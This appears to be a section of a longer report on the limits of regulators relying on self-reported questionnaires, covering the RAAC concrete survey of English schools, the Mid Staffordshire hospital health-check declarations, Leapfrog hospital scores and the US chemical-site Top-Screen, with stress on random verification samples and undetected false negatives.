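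The questionnaire was more useful for deciding where to send specialists. From the answers and other sources, DfE had identified 572 schools that might have RAAC. Specialists had assessed 196 of them and confirmed RAAC at 65, or about one in three. Twenty-four of the 65 needed immediate action. The confirmation rate was the same as in the invented example of 10,000 buildings, and as in that example, it could not be used to work out how many schools with RAAC the questionnaire had missed.

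### The closures of August 2023

Specialists graded the RAAC they found as critical, high, medium or low. Until the end of August 2023, DfE advised schools to close only the areas with critical RAAC and to monitor the rest for cracks and other defects. Three failures that summer, described by Cunliffe in the Public Accounts Committee's *The condition of school buildings* (2023), undermined the grading. Two panels, one in a commercial building and one in a school elsewhere in the UK, gave way but caught on a beam, so DfE's engineers could examine them. The engineers concluded that both panels would have been rated non-critical in a visual inspection before they failed. In late August, RAAC that specialists had graded as low risk came down in an English school while workmen were drilling into it.

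On 31 August, days before the start of term, DfE advised schools to close every space with confirmed RAAC. Its first list named 147 schools, of which 20 taught partly online, 19 delayed the start of term and four taught entirely online. DfE had considered drilling into the ends of panels to find out which were safe, but it would have had to empty and prop up each room first, which would have been about as disruptive as making the roof safe.

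The new policy stopped using the unreliable grading to make the decision, which made the questionnaire much more important. A classroom now closed if the operator answered "yes" and a surveyor confirmed it, but generally stayed open without a visit if the operator answered "no". According to the Department for Education's *Background on RAAC management information*, engineers surveyed buildings when an operator's answer, or the department's own casework, pointed to RAAC.

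DfE then gave operators four days to supply the missing answers and warned that it would probably have to publish information about schools where there was still uncertainty, Tes reported. A surveyor cited in Building's *Proportion of RAAC likely to be higher among schools yet to return* expected the schools that had not replied to have more RAAC than the rest. By 14 September the response rate was 98.6%. Four days left little time to inspect above ceilings, and the threat of publication gave operators a reason to claim certainty. But Barran suspected that some erred on the side of caution, because anyone less than 100% sure would get a building survey. It is hard to say which pressure was stronger.

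DfE's records of the answers also contained mistakes. Schools Week's *Fears over DfE RAAC list after wrong leaders ‘threatened’* reported that at least six school and trust leaders received warnings for not replying, although they had returned the questionnaire months earlier. DfE called such discrepancies rare. A more worrying case was Farlingaye High in Woodbridge, whose operator had identified RAAC in several blocks soon after the questionnaire came out. DfE did not tell the school to close them until the operator pointed out the omission.

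The list of confirmed cases could also make careful operators look bad. Essex had 53 schools on it and a third of all the affected pupils. Barran thought one reason was that the council had done an outstanding job of looking for RAAC. Essex may also have built more schools with it, but she said DfE would not know until it had surveyed the whole country. Anyone who used the list to rank danger risked mistaking a thorough search for a worse problem, as a family can when comparing nursing homes by their published fall rates.

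### How much confidence is worth

At the Public Accounts Committee's hearing on 11 September, Cunliffe promised to check a sample of the schools that had answered "no". Surveyors would visit some of them, and DfE would examine "the reasons that were given for that confidence", such as a new roof. Examining the reasons was sensible, because "very confident" on its own shows only how the respondent feels, but DfE can check a reason like a new roof against an invoice.

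The next day, Tes' *Almost 1 in 4 heads lack confidence in identifying RAAC* reported a poll of 1,706 school leaders by Teacher Tapp, a polling service. It had asked how confident they were that they had been able to identify RAAC on their site. On a five-point scale, 17% chose the lowest rating and 6% the second lowest, a total of 23%. Another 43% chose the highest rating, very confident, and 14% chose the next one down. Just over a tenth said they could not answer or that the question was not relevant.

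Many of these leaders had probably not filled in the questionnaire themselves, and a head whose school dates from 2010 can have good reason to be very confident. More importantly, the poll did not compare the leaders' confidence with what surveyors found in their schools. The 23% with little or no confidence are arguably a smaller worry than leaders who were confident but wrong, because unsure leaders can ask for a surveyor and wrongly confident ones will not. The poll cannot show how many leaders were wrongly confident.

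Psychologists have made this comparison for other skills. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling studies that compared people's ratings of their own ability with measures such as test scores and supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, someone who rates themselves above average has about a 59% chance of performing above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

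Self-ratings matched performance more closely when people rated a specific skill and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively measured. Recognising exposed panels from photographs is fairly simple, but ruling out RAAC above a plaster ceiling is much harder, and few school staff would ever have learned whether an earlier judgement about concrete was right. Because the studies concern ratings of skill, they apply only indirectly to how sure someone is of a single answer. Still, neither a regulator nor anyone relying on an AI developer's poll of its own staff should assume that confident answers are accurate until they have compared confidence with accuracy.

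### Errors in both directions

DfE did learn how often a suspicion was mistaken. By 11 September its surveyors had completed more than 600 building surveys, and about two thirds had found no RAAC. Acland-Hood took this as a sign that schools were being rightly cautious, because DfE had encouraged them to report a possible problem if they were unsure. Each false positive led to a visit and no doubt some worry. Surveyors also sometimes reported RAAC where there was none. DfE originally listed 156 schools with RAAC, but nine came off the list after further surveys found none. Another school, Brand Hall, came off after staff found building records showing that its concrete was a different product.

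Acland-Hood also told the MPs that DfE was seeing "a lot more false positives than false negatives". DfE had little chance of finding false negatives, because it was sending surveyors to schools that suspected RAAC and had not yet sampled those that reported none.

In November 2023, Schools Week's *DfE must commit to funding and deadline to rid schools of RAAC* reported that three schools in Stockport had closed after extra RAAC inspections, although they had originally been cleared. The article does not make clear whether they were first cleared by a questionnaire answer or by a surveyor. If it was a surveyor, the closures show the limits of visual inspection more than those of self-reporting. Tes' *RAAC* (2024) reported that high ceilings, plasterboard and asbestos had kept surveyors from seeing parts of some schools, and that DfE told Tes in January 2024 that it had yet to complete the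 follow-up visits.

The verification sample could have shown how common false negatives were. In November 2023 the Public Accounts Committee urged DfE to assess the risk of inaccurate answers. The government agreed early in 2024, in *The condition of school buildings*, and marked the recommendation as implemented. It mentioned "significant further checks" with operators whose first answers had been uncertain, but these were not the operators that had firmly answered "no". It gave no result for the promised sample. No published result has been found since, and it is unclear whether DfE ever checked the sample.

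The government defended the exercise on the grounds that every operator with buildings from the target period had eventually replied, and every school or college that suspected RAAC had been surveyed. Once DfE decided to act, it quickly raised the number of surveying firms from three to eight and completed more than 100 surveys a week. By February 2024 it had confirmed RAAC at 234 schools and colleges, about 1% of the total, with only three cases emerging in the previous two months. Chris Goodier, a professor at Loughborough University who had earlier raised concerns about surveyors' expertise, later told MPs that DfE had engaged with the research more than any other government department.

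This is a good defence of how DfE handled suspected cases, but it is weaker on the schools that suspected nothing. The number of late finds depends on how many people are still looking, and by February DfE had closed the questionnaire and was finishing its last visits. RAAC above a plaster ceiling in a school that had answered "no" might stay unnoticed until somebody opened the ceiling or the roof failed. If one in a hundred of the roughly 14,000 schools that reported no RAAC was wrong, there would be 140 unrecorded cases, more than half the confirmed total. The rate is invented, but surveyors could have tested it by visiting a few hundred of those schools (nuclear inspectors have worked out how large such samples need to be). In its 2024 guide, DfE still told operators to be aware that RAAC might be present.

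### Building surveys or another annual form

In October 2025 the Education Committee took evidence on what DfE had learned. Patrick Hayes of the Institution of Structural Engineers told it that schools held poor data on their older buildings, and that it was not evident their estates managers had the expertise to manage those buildings. Schools have hidden weaknesses besides RAAC. They have around 13,800 "system-built" blocks, which were built quickly between 1940 and 1980, and routine visual inspections cannot detect structural faults inside them. In February 2026 the committee recommended that DfE require operators to survey and risk-assess higher-risk types of building at least every three to five years.

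The government accepted this only in part. In its reply, which the Education Committee published in April 2026, it agreed that regular surveys were essential but said the interval should depend on a building's age, condition and construction. Apart from RAAC and two types of system-built block, it knew of no historic materials or techniques that posed a high risk in well-maintained buildings. It planned to ask operators, from autumn 2026, for a "light touch annual return" confirming that they meet DfE's standards for managing school buildings. Operators that fell short would get a support plan and 12 months to improve.

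The annual return is another questionnaire, but it has some advantages over the 2022 one. Under the standards, operators should have up-to-date condition surveys. An operator knows whether it has one, and DfE can ask to see it. Admitting a shortfall brings help instead of a penalty, much like the offer that persuaded Rhode Island's car body shops to come forward. However, an up-to-date survey may be visual only, so an operator could truthfully confirm that it meets the standards while a fault remains hidden above its ceilings.

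DfE also wants operators to collect their own data on the condition of their buildings, with pilots in 2026–27 and a national rollout from autumn 2027. In 2023 Barran told MPs that it would be almost impossible to get a consistent overview if every operator did its own surveys. DfE now intends to solve that problem by setting common standards for the data. Its reply to the committee contains no plan to send surveyors to a random sample of the schools that report no problems.

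## Hospitals: declarations of compliance compared with inspections and deaths

DfE promised to visit a sample of the schools that had answered "no", but published no result. The Healthcare Commission, which regulated health services in England from 2004 to 2009, made such visits part of its yearly assessment. Every National Health Service (NHS) trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other health services, had to declare whether it met a set of national standards. The Commission then inspected some trusts because their data looked worrying and others at random. The results show roughly how often the declarations were wrong and how well other data could identify the wrong ones. In one serious failure, the Commission's assessors visited Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital, in July 2007 and accepted its declaration on every standard they checked. Eight months later the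 Commission began investigating why so many of the trust's emergency patients were dying.

### The annual health check

The Department of Health wrote the standards, and many of them required only that a trust have "systems in place". Ian Kennedy, the Commission's chairman, objected before the standards were published that what mattered was whether the systems worked. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), known as the Francis inquiry after its chairman, Robert Francis, heard that officials had intended to write detailed standards that could be audited. They gave this up to reduce the burden of regulation. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician, told the inquiry that the department had not thought about how anyone would check whether trusts met the standards.

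A trust's board answered "compliant" or "non-compliant" for each standard, with no room to explain. The board was supposed to have "reasonable assurance", meaning documents that could withstand a challenge. In 2005/06, only 22 of 570 trusts declared that they failed the standard requiring systems for telling patients how to complain. Marcia Fry, a senior Commission official, thought many of the others knew they were poor at this but had taken the standard's wording literally. If so, their answers may have been misleading even though they were true.

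The Commission compared the declarations with information it already held, including death rates, waiting times, patient polls and comments from local groups. It had more than 605 indicators in the first year and 1,267 items from over 60 sources in the second. *Automated Risk Detection*, by the Commission analysts Blunt, Chitnis and Roberts, describes the method. For each item, the system calculated how far a trust's result was from the expected level, allowing for chance. It then combined the items relevant to each standard, so several slightly poor results could raise as much concern as one very bad one. The analysts gave death rates more weight than measures of paperwork.

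The result was an estimate of the risk that a trust had wrongly declared compliance. The Commission visited the 10% of trusts with the most high-risk standards and another 10% chosen at random. At each visit, assessors checked the five standards where the risk seemed greatest. A trust that had wrongly claimed to comply received a lower score.

### What the targeted and random visits found

In 2005/06 the Commission lowered the ratings of 55 trusts after visits. The Francis inquiry described this as "not far off 10%" of all 570 trusts, but the Commission had planned to visit only a fifth of them. If it visited about 114, nearly half of the visits found that a trust's declaration was too favourable. In 2006/07 assessors made 85 visits and disagreed with 17 declarations, four of them at trusts chosen at random.

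If the 85 visits were split evenly, as planned, assessors disagreed with roughly 30% of the targeted declarations and 10% of the random ones. This fits Blunt and colleagues' summary, which reported that targeted visits found twice as much non-compliance as random ones in the first year and three times as much in the second. The summary drew on analyses by the Commission's own team, including Bardsley and colleagues' *Using routine intelligence to target inspection of healthcare providers in England* (2009). The cross-checking was clearly better than choosing trusts at random, but it worked less well for some standards, often because the Commission had little relevant data.

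Only the random visits made this comparison possible. Blunt and colleagues noted that most risk-based inspection programmes, including the Commission's smaller ones, lack a random group because inspectors visit only the organisations they already suspect.

The random visits also gave the Commission a rough idea of how many wrong declarations its targeting missed. By then it was assessing nearly 400 trusts, and it left a little over 300 unvisited. If 10% of those had also made a wrong declaration, there were about 30 more, over twice as many as the 13 that the targeted visits found. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number might have been ten or seventy. Random selection also meant that a trust with reassuring data could not be sure of avoiding a visit.

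Both error rates, however, depend on what the assessors looked at, which was mostly documents. Robert Cleary, who ran the assessments, gave the example of staff training. Assessors would ask for the training programme and a list of who had attended, but not ask the nurses whether they had finished the course or learned anything. The Commission discouraged its assessors from visiting NHS wards, although it expected them to visit wards in private hospitals, sometimes unannounced.

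Checks of this kind can wrongly fail a health body or wrongly pass one. Commission staff toured a hospital that had been rebuilt to meet a standard, but still judged the local health body non-compliant because it could not produce the right documents. That body was rated "weak" in 2007, the same year Mid Staffordshire passed its visit. The threefold difference between targeted and random visits therefore shows that the data could predict which trusts would fail to document their compliance, but it is weaker evidence that the data could predict bad care.

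### What Mid Staffordshire declared

In April 2007 the board of Mid Staffordshire declared that it met 41 of the 44 core standards. The exceptions concerned staff training, patients' consent and planning for civil emergencies. A month earlier the board had changed one answer, on whether clinicians kept their skills up to date, from non-compliant to compliant. The Commission's area manager later read the minutes and could not tell why.

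Other people had given the Commission different accounts. In March 2006 one of its own assessors, Shelagh Hawkins, followed up a complaint and found damaged, blood-stained chairs and peeling wallpaper in the accident and emergency department. That summer auditors working for the trust told the Commission that the trust's management controls were "non-existent". Hawkins also reported an audit that contradicted the trust's previous declaration. Each time, the trust promised improvements and the Commission largely accepted its word.

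In its comments on the 2007 declaration, the patients' forum, a local group that made unannounced visits, said that the emergency assessment unit fell below acceptable standards "all too frequently". In a national poll of inpatients, the trust ranked in the worst fifth of the country on ten important questions. Many patients said the wards were dirty and that doctors and nurses did not wash their hands between patients.

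In the cross-check, 903 indicators were in line with expectations, 61 were better and 77 were worse. Death rates were much worse than expected in five groups of conditions, including lung and digestive diseases. The analysts gave these figures less weight because they were a year old. Even so, the system ranked Mid Staffordshire among the riskiest trusts and selected it for a targeted visit.

Two assessors from outside the area visited the trust on 18 July 2007. They assessed five standards, which did not include the one under which the Commission had filed the death rates. They did not inspect any wards, and judged whether the wards were clean from about 24 documents, including cleaning schedules, contracts, policies and a favourable score from another inspection scheme. They noted that the patients' forum made visits, but not what it had complained about. They concluded that the trust complied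 with all five standards.

One of their documents was a letter from the Commission itself. In January 2007 Hawkins and a colleague had visited the trust to ask about infection control. They read documents and interviewed board members but did not inspect the premises. The Commission's infection control lead then wrote that she was "reassured and indeed impressed". The trust quoted her letter in its declaration, and a council committee that had been worried about hygiene took comfort from the visit. The July assessors also accepted the letter, although no one had checked her judgement on a ward.

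Mid Staffordshire would have counted as a false alarm in the Commission's statistics, because the data indicated a problem and the assessors found none. Heather Wood, who led the later investigation, concluded that the trust had been in "chaos" at the time. She blamed the method the assessors had to follow rather than their competence.

### What started the investigation

The Commission had recently begun a separate programme that looked for unusual numbers of deaths throughout the year. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2011) explains that this task requires different statistical tools from choosing whom to inspect. The programme's first alert, in July 2007, concerned Mid Staffordshire. Eleven patients had died after operations on the jejunum, part of the small intestine, when the model predicted 4.9 deaths. A second alert in August reported 11 deaths among patients with aneurysms,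 against 5.8 expected.

The trust replied to the first alert that these patients had been older and sicker than usual, and promised a full report. The Commission had to chase the trust twice for the report, and received no reply to its letter about the second alert. A single alert proved little, since the programme produced about 85 across the country and nearly all had an innocent explanation. But the Commission eventually grew more concerned as the alerts accumulated and the trust failed to explain them. In January 2008 it brought together its ratings, reviews, polls and death rates for the trust, apparently for the first time, and passed the case to its investigators.

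On 16 February the Commission received 40 letters and press reports about poor care, collected by Julie Bailey, who campaigned for patients and their families. Wood's team visited the hospital unannounced at the end of the month. They helped a woman who was about to fall out of bed where the nurses couldn't see her, and found out-of-date drugs on a resuscitation trolley. The Commission announced a full investigation in March.

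The inquiry's own summary, quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry*, says that the truth emerged partly through death rates but mainly because patients and families kept complaining. Death rates seem to have played a somewhat larger part in the investigation itself, because the Commission had already referred the case on the basis of them when the letters arrived. One of its managers said the letters put the decision beyond doubt. Neither the trust's declaration nor the visit to check it had given any warning.

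Meanwhile another regulator, Monitor, had granted the trust "foundation" status, which gave it more independence. Monitor did not know that an investigation was likely, and its chairman later said it would have suspended the application if it had known.

The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) drew on more than 300 interviews and the case notes of 30 patients who had died. Receptionists with no clinical training had been deciding how urgently emergency patients needed care. Nurses in the assessment unit had not learned to read the heart monitors and sometimes turned them off. Of the 103 patients and relatives who came forward, 99 were critical, although people with bad experiences were more likely to come forward.

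Between 2005/06 and 2007/08, the standardised death ratio for adults admitted as emergencies ranged from 127 to 145, where 100 means as many deaths as expected for similar patients. The Commission put the probability that chance explained this at less than 5%. The ratio does not show how many of the extra deaths better care would have prevented. Kennedy removed an estimate of "excess deaths" from the report before publication.

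### What Francis concluded about declarations

The Francis inquiry concluded that the annual health check was not a satisfactory way to establish whether any trust met acceptable standards of care. Francis thought the trust's leaders had probably been sincere when they promised improvements. But he criticised the Commission's reaction in 2006, when it learned that the previous year's declaration might be wrong. He said it should have asked then whether it could rely on the trust's self-assessment at all. He argued that for declarations to mean anything, the regulator had to treat an inaccurate one as a serious failing in itself, even if the trust was already correcting the underlying problem.

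Wood told the inquiry that self-assessment was not a realistic basis for regulation. She thought senior managers gave clear-cut answers to avoid further scrutiny. In 2008 she had complained to colleagues that, without her investigation, Mid Staffordshire's score of nine out of nine for standards of care would have gone unchallenged. Even after her report came out, she said, the trust kept a high mark for privacy and dignity because it had a policy and a person in charge of it.

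The health check had defenders. In a poll of 220 trusts about its second year, 93% said it had a positive effect on patient care and 67% that it had improved safety. The Commission was rating these trusts, and their opinions do not show that the declarations were accurate. But preparing a declaration could make a board examine its own hospital properly. Una O'Brien, later the Department of Health's top official, had prepared one for a London hospital trust and recalled that the board demanded rigorous justification. Cleary thought no better system could have met the government's demands for a check that covered every trust every year, targeted risk and imposed only a light burden. He may well have been right, in which case the fault lay partly in those demands.

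### Inspecting every hospital

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) took over in April 2009. In July 2010 it reported in *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010) that the trust had made considerable progress, and moved it to routine monitoring under a new law. The National Audit Office, a committee of MPs and the Department of Health soon criticised the CQC's approach and, according to *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, argued that it was not fit for purpose.

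In October 2013 the CQC began sending large teams of inspectors, clinicians and people with experience of using services into every NHS hospital. According to *Wisdom of patients*, the teams judged whether each service was safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led, and gave it one of four ratings from "outstanding" to "inadequate". By March 2017 they had visited every hospital, so the CQC no longer had to infer the state of unvisited hospitals from their declarations or data.

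The full round took nearly three and a half years, however, and most hospitals received only one rating in that time, so a rating could be years out of date. The CQC also did not publish its rules for combining the ratings of individual services into one for the whole hospital.

Inspecting every site is also expensive. *Intelligent Monitoring?* counted about 1,400 inspectors for 49,528 hospitals, care homes, surgeries and other sites, or one for every 35. The CQC therefore still used statistics to decide which sites to inspect first. It built a new tool for this after the Francis inquiry, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, so the data again influenced how long a failing hospital might wait for a visit.

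Inspectors can also be wrong. In *Accounting for failure*, a study of risk-based regulation in the NHS, an informant described hospitals "rolling out the red carpet" for visitors and sending less presentable staff on leave for the day. Unannounced visits help with this, but inspectors may still disagree about what counts as "caring", and critics have often questioned how objective such judgements are. *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing* notes that researchers still don't understand well how, or how much, inspections change care. An inspector who visits the wards could have seen what the assessors at Mid Staffordshire missed, but the rating is still a judgement, and a regulator should test it against other evidence too.

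### American hospitals' scores and their death rates

Researchers in the United States compared hospitals' answers to a safety questionnaire with patient deaths. The Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals, had sent the questionnaire to ask about their progress in adopting recommended safety practices. It scored the answers, divided the hospitals into four equal groups by score and published the ranking online. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that Leslie Kernisan of the University of California, San Francisco, and her colleagues worried that patients would assume hospitals in the top group gave safer care.

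One study covered 155 urban hospitals that had answered the questionnaire in 2006. The death rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, the size of each hospital and whether it taught medical students. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, the rates were 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2%, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2009). Scores on a shorter version of the questionnaire, covering 13 practices, were no more closely related to death rates.

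This result does not show that the hospitals gave false answers. They may have described their practices accurately, but the practices may have had little effect on deaths, or may have affected infections and injuries in ways that barely show up in death rates. Hospital managers complained that the questions were too vague to assess safety. The researchers did not send anyone to check the hospitals' answers, so they could not tell whether the answers were inaccurate or the questions were poor measures of safety. In either case, a high score would have misled patients who took it to mean a lower risk of dying.

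Leapfrog replied that the study had limitations, and called for more research and continued openness. The Society of Hospital Medicine noted that the sample covered only 14% of the hospitals that had reported scores, and that a larger sample might have revealed a small difference.

Answers to some of Leapfrog's more concrete questions were associated with better care. Among 1,860 hospitals that Leapfrog had urged to adopt certain safety measures, those with computerised ordering of drugs and tests scored 95.2% on the quality of treatment for heart attacks. Those without it scored 92.0%, and those that chose not to report scored 90.1%. The computers may not have caused the difference, since well-run hospitals are probably more likely to buy them. But whether a hospital has such a system is a much clearer question than how far it has progressed towards a safety practice. The low score of the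 hospitals that chose not to report also suggests that declining to report can be a sign of worse care.

Leapfrog later gave hospitals a letter grade that combined their voluntary answers with data they had to report publicly, according to *Dissecting Leapfrog* (2019), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website. *Hospital Rating Organizations’ Quality and Patient Safety Scores* records that hospitals could still receive a grade if they declined to fill in the questionnaire.

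## American chemical sites: an online form that decided who was inspected

Unlike the Healthcare Commission, which checked some English trusts' declarations at random, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built no random check into the programme it set up in 2007 to protect chemical sites from terrorists. Operators filled in an online questionnaire called the Top-Screen, software sorted the sites by risk, and DHS verified the answers only for sites that came out as high-risk. An operator whose arithmetic made its site look safer than it was could therefore escape both inspection and any check of the arithmetic, even though choosing where to inspect is usually the safest use of an operator's answers.

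### From a list of chemicals to an inspection

Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, DHS listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. Any operator that held a listed chemical at or above its threshold had to complete a Top-Screen, though the law exempted some sites, such as waterworks and military bases. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. The rules therefore applied to universities, food manufacturers and warehouses as well as chemical plants. Nearly 37,000 sites had submitted a Top-Screen by January 2015, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015).

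Operators entered the site's location and the quantity of each chemical it held. DHS considered three kinds of attack: terrorists might release a chemical on the spot, steal it for use elsewhere, or mix water into a shipment so that it gave off toxic gas. For a toxic release on the spot, DHS also asked for the Distance of Concern, the radius within which brief exposure to the toxic cloud could seriously injure or kill people. Operators calculated it with RMP*Comp, EPA's online calculator, by entering details such as the quantity of the chemical and the type of terrain. DHS then used the distance to estimate how many people an attack would kill.

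The software either classified the site as not high-risk or provisionally assigned it to one of four risk tiers. High-risk sites then went through three more steps.

| Step | What the operator supplied | What DHS did |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen | Chemicals, quantities and, for toxic releases, the Distance of Concern | Sorted the site by software |
| Vulnerability assessment | The site's critical assets and weaknesses | Confirmed or changed the tier |
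| Security plan | Existing and planned measures, set against 18 standards | Reviewed the plan, inspected the site and approved the plan or sent it back |
| Compliance inspection | Access to the site | Checked that the measures were in place |

DHS inspectors did not visit until the third step, and 80% of sites never got beyond the first. Those sites generally had no further duties under the programme. About 2,900 sites had a final tier in April 2015, and their operators had to meet standards on matters ranging from fences to cybersecurity. An operator that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $25,000 a day or have to stop operating.

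### Recalculating the distance

GAO drew a random sample of 475 sites from the 36,811 that had submitted a Top-Screen. Of these, 91 had reported a toxic-release chemical above the threshold. For each of the 91, GAO took the chemical, quantity and terrain from the operator's latest Top-Screen, entered them into RMP*Comp as DHS's guidance required, and compared the resulting distance with the one the operator had reported.

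This was close to a verification sample, but GAO checked the answers on paper, without visiting the sites to measure what was in the tanks. GAO calculated distances from the quantities operators had reported, so it could find distances that did not follow from the operators' figures but not false quantities.

GAO used the results to make estimates for all the sites that had submitted a Top-Screen. Because it had tested only 91 sites, it gave a range for each estimate, calculated so that 95% of such samples would produce a range containing the true number.

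| | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a toxic-release chemical above the threshold | 6,409 | 7,749 | 9,092 |
| Sites that misreported the distance | 2,798 | 4,173 | 5,822 |
| Sites that reported too short a distance | 1,213 | 2,384 | 4,129 |

GAO said in its summary that more than 2,700 sites, or at least 44% of those with a toxic-release threat, had misreported the distance. These figures are the low ends of its estimates. The central estimate is about 54%, which corresponds to 49 of the 91 sites in the test. Of those 49, 28 had reported too short a distance.

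One operator held more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia and reported a distance of 0.9 miles. The correct distance was at least 2.4 miles. A circle with a 2.4-mile radius has about seven times the area of one with a 0.9-mile radius, so if people lived evenly across the area, the operator had left out about six in seven of those at risk.

DHS officials accepted that some operators had probably made mistakes. They told GAO they did not verify the distances because most of these operators would already know RMP*Comp from their work for EPA. But EPA let operators account for dikes, drains and enclosures that would contain an accidental spill, which can shorten the calculated distance. DHS told operators to ignore these features because it was concerned with deliberate releases. An experienced operator that copied its EPA figure into the Top-Screen could therefore report too short a distance.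 GAO did not trace individual errors to this cause, which would not explain why some sites reported too long a distance.

### Why an honest mistake did as much harm as a lie

Suppose the operators of two sites should each report 2.4 miles but report 0.9, one to hide the danger and the other because of a misread instruction. DHS's software treats the two reports alike. If that number keeps the sites out of the high-risk group, neither operator has to write a security plan or admit an inspector, and the people living nearby are no safer where the error was honest.

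DHS was more likely to correct an overstated distance than an understated one. If overstating the distance put a site in the high-risk group, DHS would verify the site's Top-Screen and ask for a vulnerability assessment. Understating it could keep a site out of that group, so that it got neither check. Much like England's Department for Education when it sent surveyors only to schools that suspected they had weak concrete, DHS was better placed to find its false positives than its false negatives.

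However, honest mistakes of this kind are much easier to find than lies. DHS had kept every Top-Screen, with the information needed to recalculate the distance, and could have repeated GAO's test on all of them without visiting any sites. An operator who lied carefully would have understated the quantity of the chemical too, so the recalculated distance would have matched the reported one. GAO's 44% therefore measures miscalculation, and nobody knows how many operators concealed what they held.

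Other operators, knowingly or not, never filled in the form. In 2013 DHS compared its records with EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 sites that seemed to be missing from its own. Nearly half had already submitted the form. In the end 1,056 sites had to submit it, and by April 2015 DHS had judged 24 of them high-risk and had yet to decide on 44. Even if all 44 turned out to be high-risk, the share would be about 6%, slightly below the 8% or so among all the sites that had submitted the form. So the missing sites were probably no more dangerous than the rest, unlike the American hospitals that declined to report to Leapfrog and scored worst on heart attack care. Still, the programme had overlooked at least 24 high-risk sites until DHS compared the lists. When DHS asked all 50 states for similar lists, only 14 responded.

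### How many sites were in the wrong category

DHS accepted all of GAO's recommendations but disputed how much the errors mattered. It also considered other factors when categorising a site, so a wrong distance did not always change the category. When GAO asked it to estimate the effect, DHS ran corrected distances for the sampled sites through its software and found one high-risk site that might be in the wrong category. GAO could not check this result because it had no access to the software. If the result was right, about 85 high-risk sites across the country might have been miscategorised, but because this estimate is based on a single case, the number could be anywhere from two to 543.

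In its reply, DHS called the likely impact "extremely minimal" because only 85 of some 37,000 sites were affected, and perhaps as few as two. GAO responded that the number could also be as high as 543. Most of the 37,000 sites were never going to be high-risk, so a better comparison is with the roughly 2,900 that DHS was regulating as high-risk. Eighty-five is about 3% of that number and 543 is about 19%. The most likely figure is fairly reassuring, but one case in 91 was too little evidence for DHS to rule out a serious gap.

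DHS also argued that the distance affected only the provisional tier, because the vulnerability assessment would inform the final one. This is true of sites that reached the second step, but most sites never had to submit an assessment, as GAO pointed out. An assessment therefore could not have corrected the error when the Top-Screen wrongly cleared a site.

### Plans that DHS counted as finished work

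Even at the high-risk sites, DHS sometimes took operators at their word. An operator could get its security plan approved partly by promising to install fences, alarms or other measures by a set date. In its published figure for the programme's performance, DHS counted promised measures as done once the date had passed, and it did not correct the figure if inspectors later found the work unfinished.

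DHS began compliance inspections in September 2013, six years into the programme. Of the 69 sites with completed reports by February 2015, 34 had missed the deadline for at least one measure. Inspectors recommended enforcement action against one of the 34, but DHS decided to work with that operator instead. The 69 sites were not a random sample, so the rate may differ at other sites, but it was high enough to make the published metric unreliable.

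### What DHS changed

DHS searched the Top-Screens of all sites with toxic-release chemicals above the threshold and identified 158 sites that could cause the greatest harm. According to GAO's follow-up, 156 of them had submitted new Top-Screens by May 2017, and DHS had finished reviewing 145. A specialist looked for doubtful entries, such as an odd temperature or pressure, and staff were to contact the operator about them. From late 2015, DHS also required officials to verify that a planned security measure was in place before counting it.

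The most important change came on 1 October 2016, when DHS launched a new Top-Screen that no longer asked for the Distance of Concern. Operators described their chemicals and sites, and DHS calculated how far a toxic cloud would spread and how many people it would reach. Operators could no longer get the distance wrong by using EPA's rules or misreading the calculator. DHS still depended on them to report the right chemicals and quantities, and an operator that consistently understated its stock could probably have passed the review.

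In 2018 GAO found that DHS had improved how it identified high-risk sites, but that the department did not measure how much less vulnerable those sites had become.

### The programme since July 2023

DHS then lost the power to require any of this, because the programme's authority ended under the law on 27 July 2023, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 4470 Not Considered in Senate* (2023). The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before its recess, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023).

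Congress had still not restored the programme three years later. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) describes it as discontinued and reproduces a letter of 24 August setting out DHS's legal position. DHS can no longer require operators to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or carry out their security plans. In 2023 it had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 sites as high-risk. The operators of those sites now decide what security the sites need.

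The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, argued for renewing it in HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*. CISA wrote that it had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month and had found security gaps in more than a third of them. The operators of these sites knew that DHS considered the sites high-risk and could inspect them. CISA also estimated that at least 180 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals in the four months after the programme lapsed. That figure must be a projection from earlier years, since operators no longer had to tell CISA what they held.

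CISA still offers voluntary help through its ChemLock program, but it has cut most of the on-site assessments. Its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025. Representatives of six companies and three trade associations told GAO that they used to discuss their weaknesses openly with CISA staff they knew, without fear of being penalized. They said trust had declined as those people left. GAO cautioned that these views might not be typical. If they are, CISA has lost an informal source of information as well as the compulsory one.

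CISA told GAO that it had not assessed how the lapse affected security. GAO wanted to examine the programme's old inspection and enforcement data, but CISA no longer kept them in a form that GAO could readily review or rely on. If Congress revives the programme, DHS will probably have to start by asking every operator to fill in a Top-Screen again.

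## Defence contractors: from scoring their own cybersecurity to outside audits

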